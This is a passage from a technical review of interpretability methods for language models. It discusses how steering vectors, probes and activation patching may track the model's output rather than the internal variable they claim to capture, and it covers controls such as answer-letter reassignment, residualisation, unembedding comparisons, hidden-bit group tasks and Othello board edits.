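The same reassignment works for activation patching. In Mueller, Geiger and colleagues' *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the source and base prompts differ in both the position of the right answer and the letters that label the choices. If a patch transfers the position, the model should give the letter that the base prompt has at the position of the source's right answer. If it transfers the letter, the model should give the source's letter. On easy science questions, DAS found directions in Llama-3.1 that, at the best layers, produced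 the output predicted for position in 84% of cases and the output predicted for the letter in 99%. One network can thus contain both variables, and a researcher who never varies the letters cannot tell which one a patch has transferred.

### The part of the direction that moves the letters

Gao and colleagues next asked which part of the CAA direction produced the letter effect. At the last token before the answer, they computed the gradient of the logit difference between each pair of letters:

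g = ∇_h [logit(C) − logit(A)], and likewise for the other pairs

They scaled the gradients from many training prompts to length 1 and stacked them in a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives the few directions that best summarise the gradients. Gao and colleagues kept 4 to 16 of them, depending on the model, enough to capture at least 90% of the squared length of the gradients on other prompts. If U is the matrix whose columns are these directions, the steering vector v splits into two orthogonal parts:

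v = UUᵀv + (v − UUᵀv)

The part inside the subspace contained 15.4% of the direction's squared norm, so it was about 39% as long as the whole direction. Adding only this part kept 96.3% of the extraction-index effect under the five reassignments (interval 95.8 to 96.7%). Adding only the remaining part, which had 84.6% of the squared norm, kept 1.0% of the effect. Stretching the remaining part to the original direction's length made no real difference.

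Some of this concentration follows from the mathematics. A small push changes the letter logits only through its overlap with their gradients, whatever the push represents, so a subspace that captures most of the gradients should account for most of the effect. A direction that truly encoded a social norm and changed the answer through the same logits would produce a similar split. The evidence tying the effect to the letters is that it persists after their meanings change.

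As a control, Gao and colleagues built a steering direction from gradients alone, averaging those that favour the target's original letter over the source's and scaling the result to the same length as the CAA vector. The extraction-index effect was 0.417, compared with 0.215 for CAA, and it exceeded the semantic-label effect by 0.526, compared with 0.236 for CAA. A direction built only to move letters therefore produces the same pattern as CAA, but more strongly. Random directions inside the subspace had almost no extraction-index effect (0.009), so CAA's effect must depend on its particular direction within the subspace.

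Removing the subspace reduced the semantic-label effect from 0.018 to 0.006 rather than uncovering a stronger effect of meaning. This split relies on the gradient at one position and layer, and it is not the only way to remove the output's share from a direction.

### Cases where the effect follows the meaning

A method that steers selected attention heads, instead of the whole residual stream, gave the same ordering as CAA on NormBank in three models. In Llama, it failed to raise the target answer even with the original letters, although the best head's probe was 78.5% accurate. Results varied more on other datasets.

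On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, the extraction-index effect was larger on average under all five reassignments. The effect followed the letter in Gemma, Llama and Mistral, with average differences of 3.09, 1.27 and 2.65. In Qwen it followed the meaning under every reassignment, with a difference of −1.97. Models that handle the task well may be easier to steer by meaning, since Qwen was also the most accurate of the four for most letter assignments. Accuracy cannot fully explain the difference, however, because Gemma answered 64 to 67% of the questions correctly and showed the strongest letter effect.

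Social Chemistry 101, in which models rate actions as bad, ok or good, gave the opposite result to NormBank. The semantic-label effect was positive and larger than the extraction-index effect under all five reassignments, which is good evidence that CAA does not always produce a letter direction. But the difference may be due as much to the layers as to the dataset, because Gao and colleagues used middle layers for this test, and the semantic-label effect was also larger at the halfway layer on NormBank. The pairs were also unrelated actions rather than the same action in two contexts, as on NormBank.

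Researchers can also build directions that depend less on letters. Gao and colleagues averaged the directions fitted under all six assignments and rescaled the result to the original length. In every model, the effect then followed the labels' meaning more relative to the identifier, and only in Mistral did it still follow the identifier slightly more than the meaning. The gain under the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, while the gain when models answered with the label words rose from 2.85 to 3.91. So the fitted directions contained some information about the norm, though most of the original gain had come from the letters.

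A direction can be unreliable even when the letters are balanced. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised which letter stood for the desired answer while fitting directions for 40 datasets. This should have prevented a bias towards A or B, yet in many datasets the direction still worked much better when the desired answer had one particular letter. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

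Free-text responses provide another check because they don't use answer letters. Gao and colleagues reproduced three published CAA directions on two Llama-2 chat models and had three language models score 918 written responses from 0 to 10. These scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores on a sample of 180.

| Behaviour | Change in multiple-choice margin, 7B / 13B | Change in written responses, average |
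|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2.82 / 3.81 | 1.60 [0.84, 2.44] |
| Refusal | 2.80 / 3.76 | −0.13 [−0.54, 0.18] |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 / −0.66 | 1.11 [0.57, 1.75] |

An effect can follow the meaning of a multiple-choice answer rather than its letter and still not carry over to free text. The refusal direction's effect stayed almost the same when Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, so it was not just a push towards a letter. But the direction did not make the models refuse more often in their own words. The sycophancy direction made the models' text more sycophantic without increasing sycophancy in multiple choice, so a null result in one format does not rule out an effect in another.

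### Answers without an arbitrary code

An effect that follows the meaning of an answer may still depend on the output. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, steered Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety, using the difference of means between correct and wrong answers. Steering favoured whichever answer the model had already given more probability, even when that answer was wrong. They scored the answers' full text, so a preference for a particular answer letter cannot explain this.

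They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. In Gemma-3-12B, such a probe picked the correct answer to 83% of new science questions, compared with 65% for choosing the answer text with the highest average log-probability per token. A direction that seems to encode correctness may therefore encode the probability the model assigns to an answer, which is a property of the output. Reassigning letters would not reveal this, because an answer can keep its probability when its letter changes.

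When the output labels are ordinary words, a researcher can instead change which label is right. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied a version of Llama-3.2-1B that answered "entailment" to almost every logic question. A vector fitted to the difference between the model's successes and failures raised accuracy on contradictions from 0 to 100%. On entailment questions, the same vector reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% by producing false "contradiction" answers, so it had not repaired the model's logic. This test detects a general push towards one label, but it cannot distinguish a push towards the word "contradiction" from a push towards judging everything contradictory.

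Neither kind of test is easy to apply to the birth-year experiments. The digits 1957 already mean the year 1957, and the prompt does not define a code that the researcher could shuffle. Asking the model for a letter that stands for a decade would create a new task, and if the intervention failed there, the reason could be that a direction fitted to stated years does not transfer.

A network that predicts a physical quantity, such as the position of a moving object, has no prompt in which to redefine its output. Changing the units doesn't remove the linear tie, because if y′ = cy, then z = a·y + b becomes z = (a/c)·y′ + b, which is still linear. The researcher instead has to remove the output's contribution from the data or the direction, or test whether later computation uses the edited value for anything besides producing the output.

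## Removing output information from the data and the direction

Researchers who cannot redefine the output have four main ways to control for it. They can subtract it from the probed variable, hold it constant across pairs of inputs, compare the probe direction with one that only raises the output, or remove the component of the probe direction that corresponds to the output.

### Subtracting the output from the variable

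Residualising a variable means keeping only the part that another variable does not predict. The researcher regresses z on y across the inputs, keeps the remainder, and fits the probe to that:

r = z − (a·y + b)

In an earlier example, z was 0.5·h₁ + h₂ and the output y was h₁. Removing the output information from z leaves h₂, so the probe finds the direction (0, 1). Steering along this direction leaves y unchanged, which correctly shows that the network does not use this part of z.

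If the variable z is an exact linear function of the output y, the residual r is zero for every input and there is nothing left to probe, so no analysis of such data can determine whether a direction represents the variable or the output. If the relationship is noisy, r may still be very small. For example, if y explains 99% of the variance in z, the standard deviation of r is a tenth of that of z.

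In the birth-year experiments, removing output information would leave nothing of Heinzerling and Inui's target, which was the year the model stated. Emneby and colleagues used true birth years, so the remainder would consist mainly of the model's mistakes. A probe that predicted this remainder would show that the network had some information about the right year when it gave a wrong one.

Residualising can also mislead when the network does use the variable. Suppose z = h₁ and y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ has variance 4 and h₂ has variance 1. The regression gives a = 0.8, so

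r = h₁ − 0.8·(h₁ + h₂) = 0.2·h₁ − 0.8·h₂

Moving the activation along the probe direction (0.2, −0.8) changes y by 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, even though a higher z raises y in this network. At a given y, a high z goes with a low h₂, so the probe mostly measures h₂ with its sign reversed.

Researchers can also residualise the activations h by predicting them from the unwanted variable and subtracting the prediction. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe of reasoning types this way. The study ran 750 problems through Qwen3-14B, drawn from three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type with 100% accuracy. After the activations were residualised against the benchmark's name, the number of answer options and the length of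 the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation came entirely from the format of the tasks. The drop in accuracy cannot support this, because each benchmark supplied all the problems of one type, which ties reasoning type exactly to the benchmark rather than to the output. Subtracting what the benchmark's name predicts removes roughly the average activation of each benchmark, and with it any average difference between reasoning types. The same step reduced the accuracy of a probe for the benchmark itself to 33.5%, even though the benchmarks do differ in format. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. The number of options cannot fully explain the separation,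 because the original probe was still almost perfect on the 500 problems with four options.

Their steering test is also inconclusive. Steering from one type's average activation towards another's corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers tested, compared with 31.7% for random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives p = 6/21 = 0.286. The test used at most 15 problems, so each extra correct answer raised the rate by at least 6.7 percentage points, and only a large effect could have been detected.

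### Inputs with the same output and different values of the variable

To break an exact tie, a researcher needs new inputs that share an output but differ in the variable. For example, one prompt could ask when a person born in 1950 was born, and another could ask when a person born in 1920 turned 30. Both answers are 1950, but the birth years differ.

Fixing the answer creates a new confound, because the birth year then depends entirely on which question the prompt contains. One solution is to fit a probe on the birth questions alone and apply it to questions about when a person born in 1920 turned 20, 30 or 40. The probe's prediction should stay the same across these ages if the probe tracks the birth year, but rise with age if it tracks the upcoming answer.

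Matched pairs are better for finding a representation than for testing its use. If the researcher averages the difference in activations over many pairs to get a direction v, and the output is y = u·h, then

u·v = average of (y_i − y_j) = 0

Steering along v leaves this output unchanged whether or not the network uses the variable, so the intervention is informative only if the researcher measures some other output.

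*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, by Shai and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence from matched outputs. It explains the idea with a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who joins partway through and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. An observer who sees 10 cannot tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, and also considers them equally likely. If the next symbol is 0, the first observer knows that another 0 will follow, while the second knows that a 1 will. A network that kept only its current prediction would lose the information it needs one step later.

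The experiment used a more complicated process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from a transformer's activations to these belief states and measured the distance between every pair of states in the map's output. These distances matched those between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched those between next-symbol probabilities with an R² of only 0.31.

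The same comparison cannot separate belief from prediction in Mess3, the process Emneby and colleagues used to test their probes. The exact linear tie between the two makes the distance between two predictions always proportional to the distance between the corresponding beliefs.

Fitting the map to belief states favors them in the RRXOR comparison. But the map separated belief states with the same next-symbol probabilities, which would have been impossible if the activations had contained only those probabilities. The network therefore represented more than its next output. Shai and colleagues state that they did not directly test whether the network uses this representation to update its beliefs.

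Intervening on RRXOR would be harder than intervening on Mess3. The belief states did not appear in the final layer or any other single layer, but only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. Distinctions that do not affect the next symbol can disappear before the unembedding, so an edit at one layer may change only part of the belief state. The task also does not require a linear representation of the belief states. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without one.

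### Comparing the direction with the unembedding

A vector αv added to the residual stream stays there, so it directly changes the logit of token k by αu_k·v, ignoring the final normalisation and any changes the later layers make in response. Applying the unembedding to v, as the logit lens does to an activation, measures only this direct effect.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used the direct part as a control. They studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". Their model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which its developers made by training the base model Llama-3.1-8B further on reasoning. They averaged activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each instance of backtracking and subtracted the overall average. To check whether the resulting vector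 simply promoted the usual words, they computed a score:

s(v) = average of u_k·v over all tokens k that contain "wait" or "but"

The vector from layer 10 of the base model had no significant positive score, but adding it to the reasoning model reliably caused backtracking. Vectors from later layers did have positive scores but steered less well. The layer 10 vector also failed to cause backtracking in the base model, where a vector that directly promoted "wait" should have worked too. A vector computed from the reasoning model's own activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the base model's, so the two models appear to share a representation that causes backtracking only in the reasoning model.

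The control rules out the vector directly making these words more likely, but it could still make "wait" more likely through its effect on later layers. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking in the steering experiments by how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm", so their results can't distinguish this effect from real backtracking. Adding random noise also made "wait" noticeably more common, though less so than the vector did. When they used the direction as a probe, its readings did not closely track backtracking, and they suspect that the direction is one of several signals the model responds to.

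For many concepts, the direct part predicts how well steering works, as Billa found with the logit lens. Parity (whether a number is odd or even) was an exception in Gemma-2-2B. The logit lens was right 27% of the time, but the steering vector ranked the target word only 13,440th in the vocabulary, and steering raised its probability by 0.003. For gender, the vector pointed towards "she", but steering raised its probability by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to a starting probability of about 0.4, although that left room for a much larger rise.

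The pattern does not hold for every kind of steering vector. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors, which are the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task minus the average on prompts without them. Across 12 tasks and six models, steering worked but the logit lens failed at every layer in 10 of 72 combinations, and the reverse happened in only three. For naming capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 produced the right answer 88% of the time, but the logit lens placed that answer among the top ten tokens in at most 5.6% of cases. Even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy, the logit lens mostly gave high scores to unrelated tokens.

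Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, while the logit lens applies only to the next token. The two studies also built their vectors differently. Billa contrasted prompts that had one particular answer with prompts that had others, so the vector could point at that answer. Nadaf averaged over many answers, and the same vector had to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan. A fixed change to the logits could do this only if the model already ranked the right city close behind its first choice. Such vectors are harder to explain as output directions because the task does not determine the answer.

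A stricter control steers with the unembedding direction itself and compares the results. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, for models that call external tools, such as a weather service, by writing the tool's name. For each of 15 tools, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two example requests, and they used the difference between two tools' averages as the steering direction. The unembedding direction was the difference between the unembedding rows for the first tokens of the two tools' names, adjusted for the final normalisation. They added each direction once, at the same length, and counted how many of the 210 ordered pairs of tools had the model switch to the target tool.

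| Model | Depth | Steering direction | Steering direction, output part removed | Output direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% | 108 | 101 | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 170 | 101 | 203 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79% | 184 | 46 | 210 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 187 | 1 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69% | 123 | 103 | 69 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80% | 183 | 147 | 175 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 91% | 189 | 37 | 205 | 2 |
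| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 188 | 2 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 63 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 160 | 130 | 197 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 166 | 69 | 209 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 165 | 1 | 210 | 1 |

(These results are for a version of the tool list in which every name starts with a different token.)

The steering direction switched more pairs than the output direction in the middle layers but fewer in the last layer. The first row for each model is the layer where the steering direction had its largest lead. Wu and colleagues chose these layers using the same requests they tested on, but the lead persisted on held-out requests. At the last layer, steering had an effect like making the first token of the tool's name more likely. On the original tool list, it switched 120, 148 and 126 pairs in the three models, while writing the target's first token for the model switched 137,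 165 and 159.

The middle-layer direction may still depend on the tool's name. Four tools on the original list had names that began with "get", and at the usual strength, steering in the main test never switched a request from one of these tools to another at any layer tested. In another test, Wu and colleagues built the directions under the original names and then renamed the tools with synonyms that had new first tokens. Part of the directions' effect carried over to the new names, but most of it did not. At the middle layers in the table's first rows, the old directions produced the new name for 44 pairs in Gemma, 13 in Qwen and 27 in Llama, compared with 126, 132 and 60 for directions rebuilt under the new names and one to four for random directions.

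In an early layer, a probe direction that steers the output better than the unembedding direction is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose h has two entries, a later layer swaps them, and the output is the first entry after the swap. The unembedding direction is (1, 0), but the output direction at the early layer is (0, 1). A probe for a variable with an exact linear tie to the output learns the direction (0, 1). It steers perfectly while the unembedding direction has no effect, even though the network only moves a number from one position to another.

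Comparing the probe with the gradient at the same layer avoids this problem but guarantees the opposite result, because no small push can have a larger effect than one of equal length along the local gradient.

### Steering with the output direction removed

A researcher can delete the part that the probe direction shares with an output direction and steer with the rest, instead of comparing the two directions. In the tool-calling experiment, this had little effect at the earliest depths in the table for Gemma, which still switched 101 of 108 pairs, or Llama, which switched 60 of 63, but Qwen fell from 123 to 103. At the last layer, almost none of the steering effect remained, even though the deleted part was small. The cosine between the steering and output directions there was 0.13 to 0.25.

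Wu and colleagues also removed the output directions of all 15 tools at once, rescaled what remained of the vector to its original length, and tested it on the original tool list. At the middle layers, 92 to 100% of the switches still occurred, while at the last layer at most two pairs switched. In a smaller test on 30 pairs in Gemma, the share of switches that still occurred was 100% at 64% depth, 93% at 73% depth, 73% at 82% depth, and zero at the last layer.

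Part of this result follows from how the residual stream works. Let R(h) be everything the later layers add to h, and let J be the matrix of its derivatives. Ignoring the final normalisation, the output is u·(h + R(h)), so a small push changes it by

αu·v + αu·(Jv)

The first term is the direct effect, and the second comes from the later layers. Removing the component along u makes the first term zero but does not constrain the second. At the last layer, J is zero because no layers follow, so the removal eliminates the whole effect by construction. The near-zero counts there therefore provide no evidence about how the model chooses a tool. The middle-layer counts are informative because they could also have been zero.

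The middle-layer result shows that the later layers respond to the direction, but it doesn't show which variable they respond to. The gradient at that layer is u + Jᵀu, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J, and removing u leaves Jᵀu in place. In the swap example, the probe direction (0, 1) has no component along the unembedding direction (1, 0), so removing that component changes nothing. The probe still steers perfectly, even though the network represents only its output.

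It is tempting to fix this by removing the full local gradient g = ∇y(h), but doing so makes the experiment worthless. The remaining direction is

v′ = v − (v·g/‖g‖²) g

and its overlap with the gradient is

g·v′ = g·v − (v·g/‖g‖²)(g·g) = 0

To first order, a push along v′ changes the output by αg·v′, which is zero whatever v represents. Suppose the network computes its output from the variable, so that y = f(z(h)). By the chain rule, g = f′(z)·∇z, so wherever f′(z) is not zero, removing g also removes the direction in which a small push changes z most. The intervention therefore gives a null result whether or not the network uses the variable, so the result can't distinguish between the two cases.

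A large push may still change the output, but only because the output function is curved. For example, if y = h₁ + h₂², the gradient at (0, 0) is (1, 0). Removing it from v = (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), and a push of α along this direction raises y by α², whether α is positive or negative. This increase is due to the shape of the output function and doesn't show what v represents. Gao and colleagues come close to removing the full gradient in this way when they delete letter gradients.

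Wu and colleagues also used patching to test how much of the natural difference in activations between two requests lies along the steering direction. They split this difference into a part along the direction and a remainder, and measured how much of the logit gap between the two tools each part recovered. Across 29 layers in five models where copying the whole difference had a clear effect, the part along the direction produced 30 to 84% of that effect and the remainder 17 to 49%. In Gemma 3 4B at 61% depth, the whole difference recovered 76% of the gap, the part along the direction 35% and the remainder 20%. The direction captures a substantial part of what normally differs between requests. But the logit gap is computed from the scores of the tools' names, so a representation of the upcoming name would also fit these results.

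Removing the gradient of one output and measuring another avoids an automatic null. Let y₁ be the birth year a model states and y₂ the age it gives for the same person in 2000, with gradients g₁ and g₂ at the layer of the edit. After the researcher removes g₁ from v, a small push changes the age by

α(g₂·v − (v·g₁)(g₁·g₂)/‖g₁‖²)

This is zero for every v only if g₂ is parallel to g₁, as it would be if both answers came from a single internal birth year. If the age answer depends on another part of v, steering can still change it. So if steering along all of v changes the age answer but steering along what remains of v after the removal does not, this suggests that both answers depend on the same direction.

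## Testing whether later computation uses the edited value

Measuring a second output, such as a person's age, is one way to check whether an edit changed an internal variable or only an answer. Varying a second input is another. Suppose the correct output depends on the probed variable z and on another input m. Changing z to z′ should then change the output by

y(z′, m) − y(z, m)

If this amount differs from one value of m to another, z and m interact. A push along the output direction adds about the same amount to y for every m, so it cannot reproduce this interaction, whereas editing z should reproduce it if the network uses z.

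In the birth-year experiments, m could be the question the network is asked. If the network uses an internal birth year, making that year 10 years later should raise its answer for the birth year by 10 and lower its answer for the person's age in 2000 by 10. A direction that only makes numbers larger would raise both answers.

Varying the second input doesn't always show whether later computation uses the edited value. In Geiger and colleagues' addition example, the network adds two numbers and then a third. Raising the internal value of the first sum by 6 raises the answer by 6 whatever the third number is, and so does steering the answer itself up by 6. Probabilities can also mislead, because the effect of a fixed push on a probability depends on its starting value. The clearest test uses a task where the edit should raise the output for one m and lower it for another, such as multiplying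 two inputs.

### A task with a hidden bit

Shih and colleagues built a test of this kind from a task with eight states. A model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then writes the state after each move. Every state has a visible part with four possible values, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order.

They used two groups of order eight, the quaternion group Q₈ and the dihedral group D₈. A group is a set of elements with a rule for multiplying them. The states of Q₈ can be written as 1, i, j and k, each with a plus or minus sign. The rules are i² = j² = k² = −1, ij = k, jk = i and ki = j, and swapping the order of two different letters reverses the sign, so ji = −k. The symbol is the visible part of the state, the sign is the hidden bit, and a move multiplies the state on the left by i, −i, j or −j. The model saw arbitrary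 letters instead of this notation.

Suppose the walk starts at 1 and the first two moves are i and j. The state becomes i·1 = i and then j·i = −k. The researcher edits the model's activation to represent k, while the text still gives the state as −k.

| Next move | Next state from −k (no edit) | Next state from k (edited) | Next state after a push towards "plus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | j | −j | j |
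| −i | −j | j | j |
| j | −i | i | i |
| −j | i | −i | i |

Changing the current sign from minus to plus should make the next sign minus for two of the four moves and plus for the other two. Pushing the output towards "plus" gives the right answer for only half of the moves.

The task also removes the linear tie between the current sign and the next one. From any state, the moves i and −i lead to opposite signs, as do j and −j. If the four moves are equally common, the current sign is uncorrelated with the next. The two sign groups then have the same average output, so the difference in their mean activations gives no reason to expect a shift in the next sign.

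### Editing the hidden bit

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the state after every move. They gave it a correct trace up to some state s and edited the activation at the token for the hidden bit, at layer 12 of 28. If s̃ is the state with the same visible part and the opposite hidden bit, and μ(s) is the average activation in state s, the edit is

h′ = h + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

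P projects onto a 16-dimensional subspace built from differences in mean activation between opposite hidden bits. They call the part of the activation in this subspace a register. In the worked example, s is −k and s̃ is k.

The edit depends on the current state but not on the next move. The model writes the next state's visible part before its hidden bit, so the added vector is not in the residual stream at the position where the model predicts the hidden bit. The edit can therefore affect that prediction only if later tokens attend to the edited one.

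After the edit, the next hidden bit matched the edited state in 80% of test cases in Q₈ and 91% in D₈. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in directions orthogonal to the register, gave a match in about 2% of cases. Replacing the entire activation with the average for s̃ worked no better than editing the register.

Two further tests address the possibility that the edit supplies an answer instead of a state. The move-swap test compares how often the model writes the bit implied by the actual next move with how often it writes the bit implied by a different move. The conflicting-continuation test is needed because the model has read all the moves before it starts the trace, so its activation at the current state might already contain the next state. For this test, Shih and colleagues copied in an activation from a real occurrence of s̃ whose own next bit differed from the correct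 one here. In Q₈, the model wrote the bit implied by the current move in 80% of cases and the copied activation's own next bit in 20%. In D₈, the split was 90% to 10%.

| Measure | Qwen, Q₈ | Qwen, D₈ | Mistral, Q₈ | Mistral, D₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the edited state | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Move-swap gap | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Conflicting-continuation gap | 0.595 | 0.805 | 0.853 | 0.886 |

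(Each gap is the difference between the two rates that the test compares. The Mistral columns come from a replication on Mistral-7B.)

The three rows are partly dependent on one another because flipping the current hidden bit always flips the next one, and the bit has only two values, so a success rate of p gives a gap of 2p − 1. In Mistral, the conflicting-continuation gaps exactly match the values this formula gives for the agreement rates (2 × 0.9265 − 1 = 0.853 in Q₈). The main evidence is agreement far above the 50% expected from a fixed push. The conflicting-continuation test also shows that a single natural activation has the same effect, even when it comes from a run leading to the other answer.

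Shih and colleagues also traced the route from the edited token to the next hidden bit. In Q₈, blocking attention between the two at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. In D₈, no single connection accounted for more than 24%, and blocking four connections together removed 69%.

The edit also worked when the model wrote its own trace, though less reliably in Q₈. Among traces that were correct up to the edit, the next bit matched the edited state in 66% of cases in Q₈, below the 70% threshold set in advance, and in 90% in D₈. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% of cases in Q₈ and 85% in D₈. Some of this persistence is expected, because once the model has written an altered state, it can compute later states from its own text.

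The result is limited because these models had been fine-tuned to write their state. The original Qwen model stayed at chance on the agreement test, and so did a version fine-tuned on the same moves and final answers without the intermediate states. Neither had learned to continue a trace, so their failure does not rule out an internal state in some other form. The experiment shows that a network can use an edited value as the variable it stands for, but not whether ordinary language models do so with variables they never had to write down, such as preference strength.

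### Function vectors

Shih and colleagues compared the register edit with function vectors, which they built by averaging the outputs of a few influential attention heads. In Q₈, a function vector produced the bit implied by the edited state in 64% of held-out cases, compared with 80% for the register edit. Only 6 to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the register subspace. A largely different edit therefore produced similar behaviour, although later layers may have converted the vector into a change in the register.

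They then tested two ordinary language tasks, converting verbs to the past tense with Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish with Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten examples with their answers shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish for "cat". Adding the function vector at one layer should restore performance on the task. If the vector works by recreating the state that correct examples produce, then copying that state from a prompt with correct examples should also work. So should a function vector whose length does not exceed that of the natural difference between the two prompts' states.

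| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation from the correct prompt, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector for the other task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

(A score of 1 is the gain from copying the final token's activation at the chosen layer and every later one.)

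Neither alternative worked. The effective vectors were far longer than the typical natural change (210.8 vs. 2.74 in Qwen and 20.2 vs. 0.78 in Llama). In Qwen, the effect was not specific to the task, since the vector for the other task worked slightly better than the right one.

The model may still have an internal state for the task even though the one-layer copy failed. The earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt, and the state may be spread over several positions or layers. Shih and colleagues also chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results do not show how common this pattern is.

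Another of their experiments uses an interaction directly, with the meaning of two answer labels as the second input. Let g₀ be the change in the score of label 0 relative to label 1 when label 0 stands for the correct answer, and g₁ the change when label 1 does. The effect then splits into

part that follows the correct answer = (g₀ − g₁)/2

part that follows the label = (g₀ + g₁)/2

The first part would be positive if the vector helped the model find the correct answer, but it was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama. The second part was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned meanings in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%, so both models could mostly apply them. As in Gao and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, part of the vector's effect remained tied to a label after the label's meaning changed.

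### Editing a square on an Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea earlier in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only the list of moves and learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01%. Probes could recover the state of every square from its activations.

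In Othello, a player may place a disc on an empty square only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The effect of changing one square therefore depends on the others. For example, a move on the first of three squares in a row is legal if that square is empty, the second holds an opponent's disc, and the third holds one of the player's own. Changing the second disc to the player's own makes the move illegal, unless the move traps discs in another direction. If the third square is empty instead, the row does not make the move legal before or after the change. Changing the move's score by a fixed amount cannot match both cases.

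Li and colleagues adjusted the activations, from the fourth layer onwards, until a probe classified a chosen square as a different colour. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted both missing and extra moves. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. On boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

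Their probes were nonlinear, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes also work if they classify discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. Adding a probe's direction at every layer to change a disc's owner cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02. The erasing result is partly tied to the output, because a square must be empty before a player can move there, but the network also had to get the other legal moves right.

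The network probably uses other information besides the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than a fully correct board. They suggest simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still worked on late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so a successful edit does not imply that the network always relies on the variable.

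Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, extended the test to several squares at once. They counted a move as predicted if its probability was above 1%, and found almost no errors over 1,000 positions. But they tried many steering strengths separately for each position, which makes a low error count easier to reach.

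The effect of an edit can also depend on the game's rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. If a row has an empty square followed by two of the player's discs, and the researcher gives the first disc to the opponent, then, considering only this row, a move on the empty square becomes legal in ordinary Othello and illegal in the variant. Directions fitted on ordinary Othello edited boards in the variant nearly as well as directions fitted on the variant itself. The same board representation therefore led to different moves under different rules, which is strong evidence that later layers use it as a representation of the board.

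Chess provides a less favourable result. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 chess-playing networks against opponents that tried to provoke illegal moves. One opponent chose moves that made the board decoded by a probe as wrong as possible. If a network relied on that board, this opponent should have been especially effective. In all twelve networks trained on random games, it provoked illegal moves less often than an opponent playing random legal moves. For example, one network trained on 10 million games made an illegal move in 54% of games against this opponent and 67% against random play.

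Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states they extracted have no causal role in most of their networks. But they probed the last layer, so no later layer could use those states. The networks may still use a board representation in earlier layers.

### Moving a readout and moving the answer

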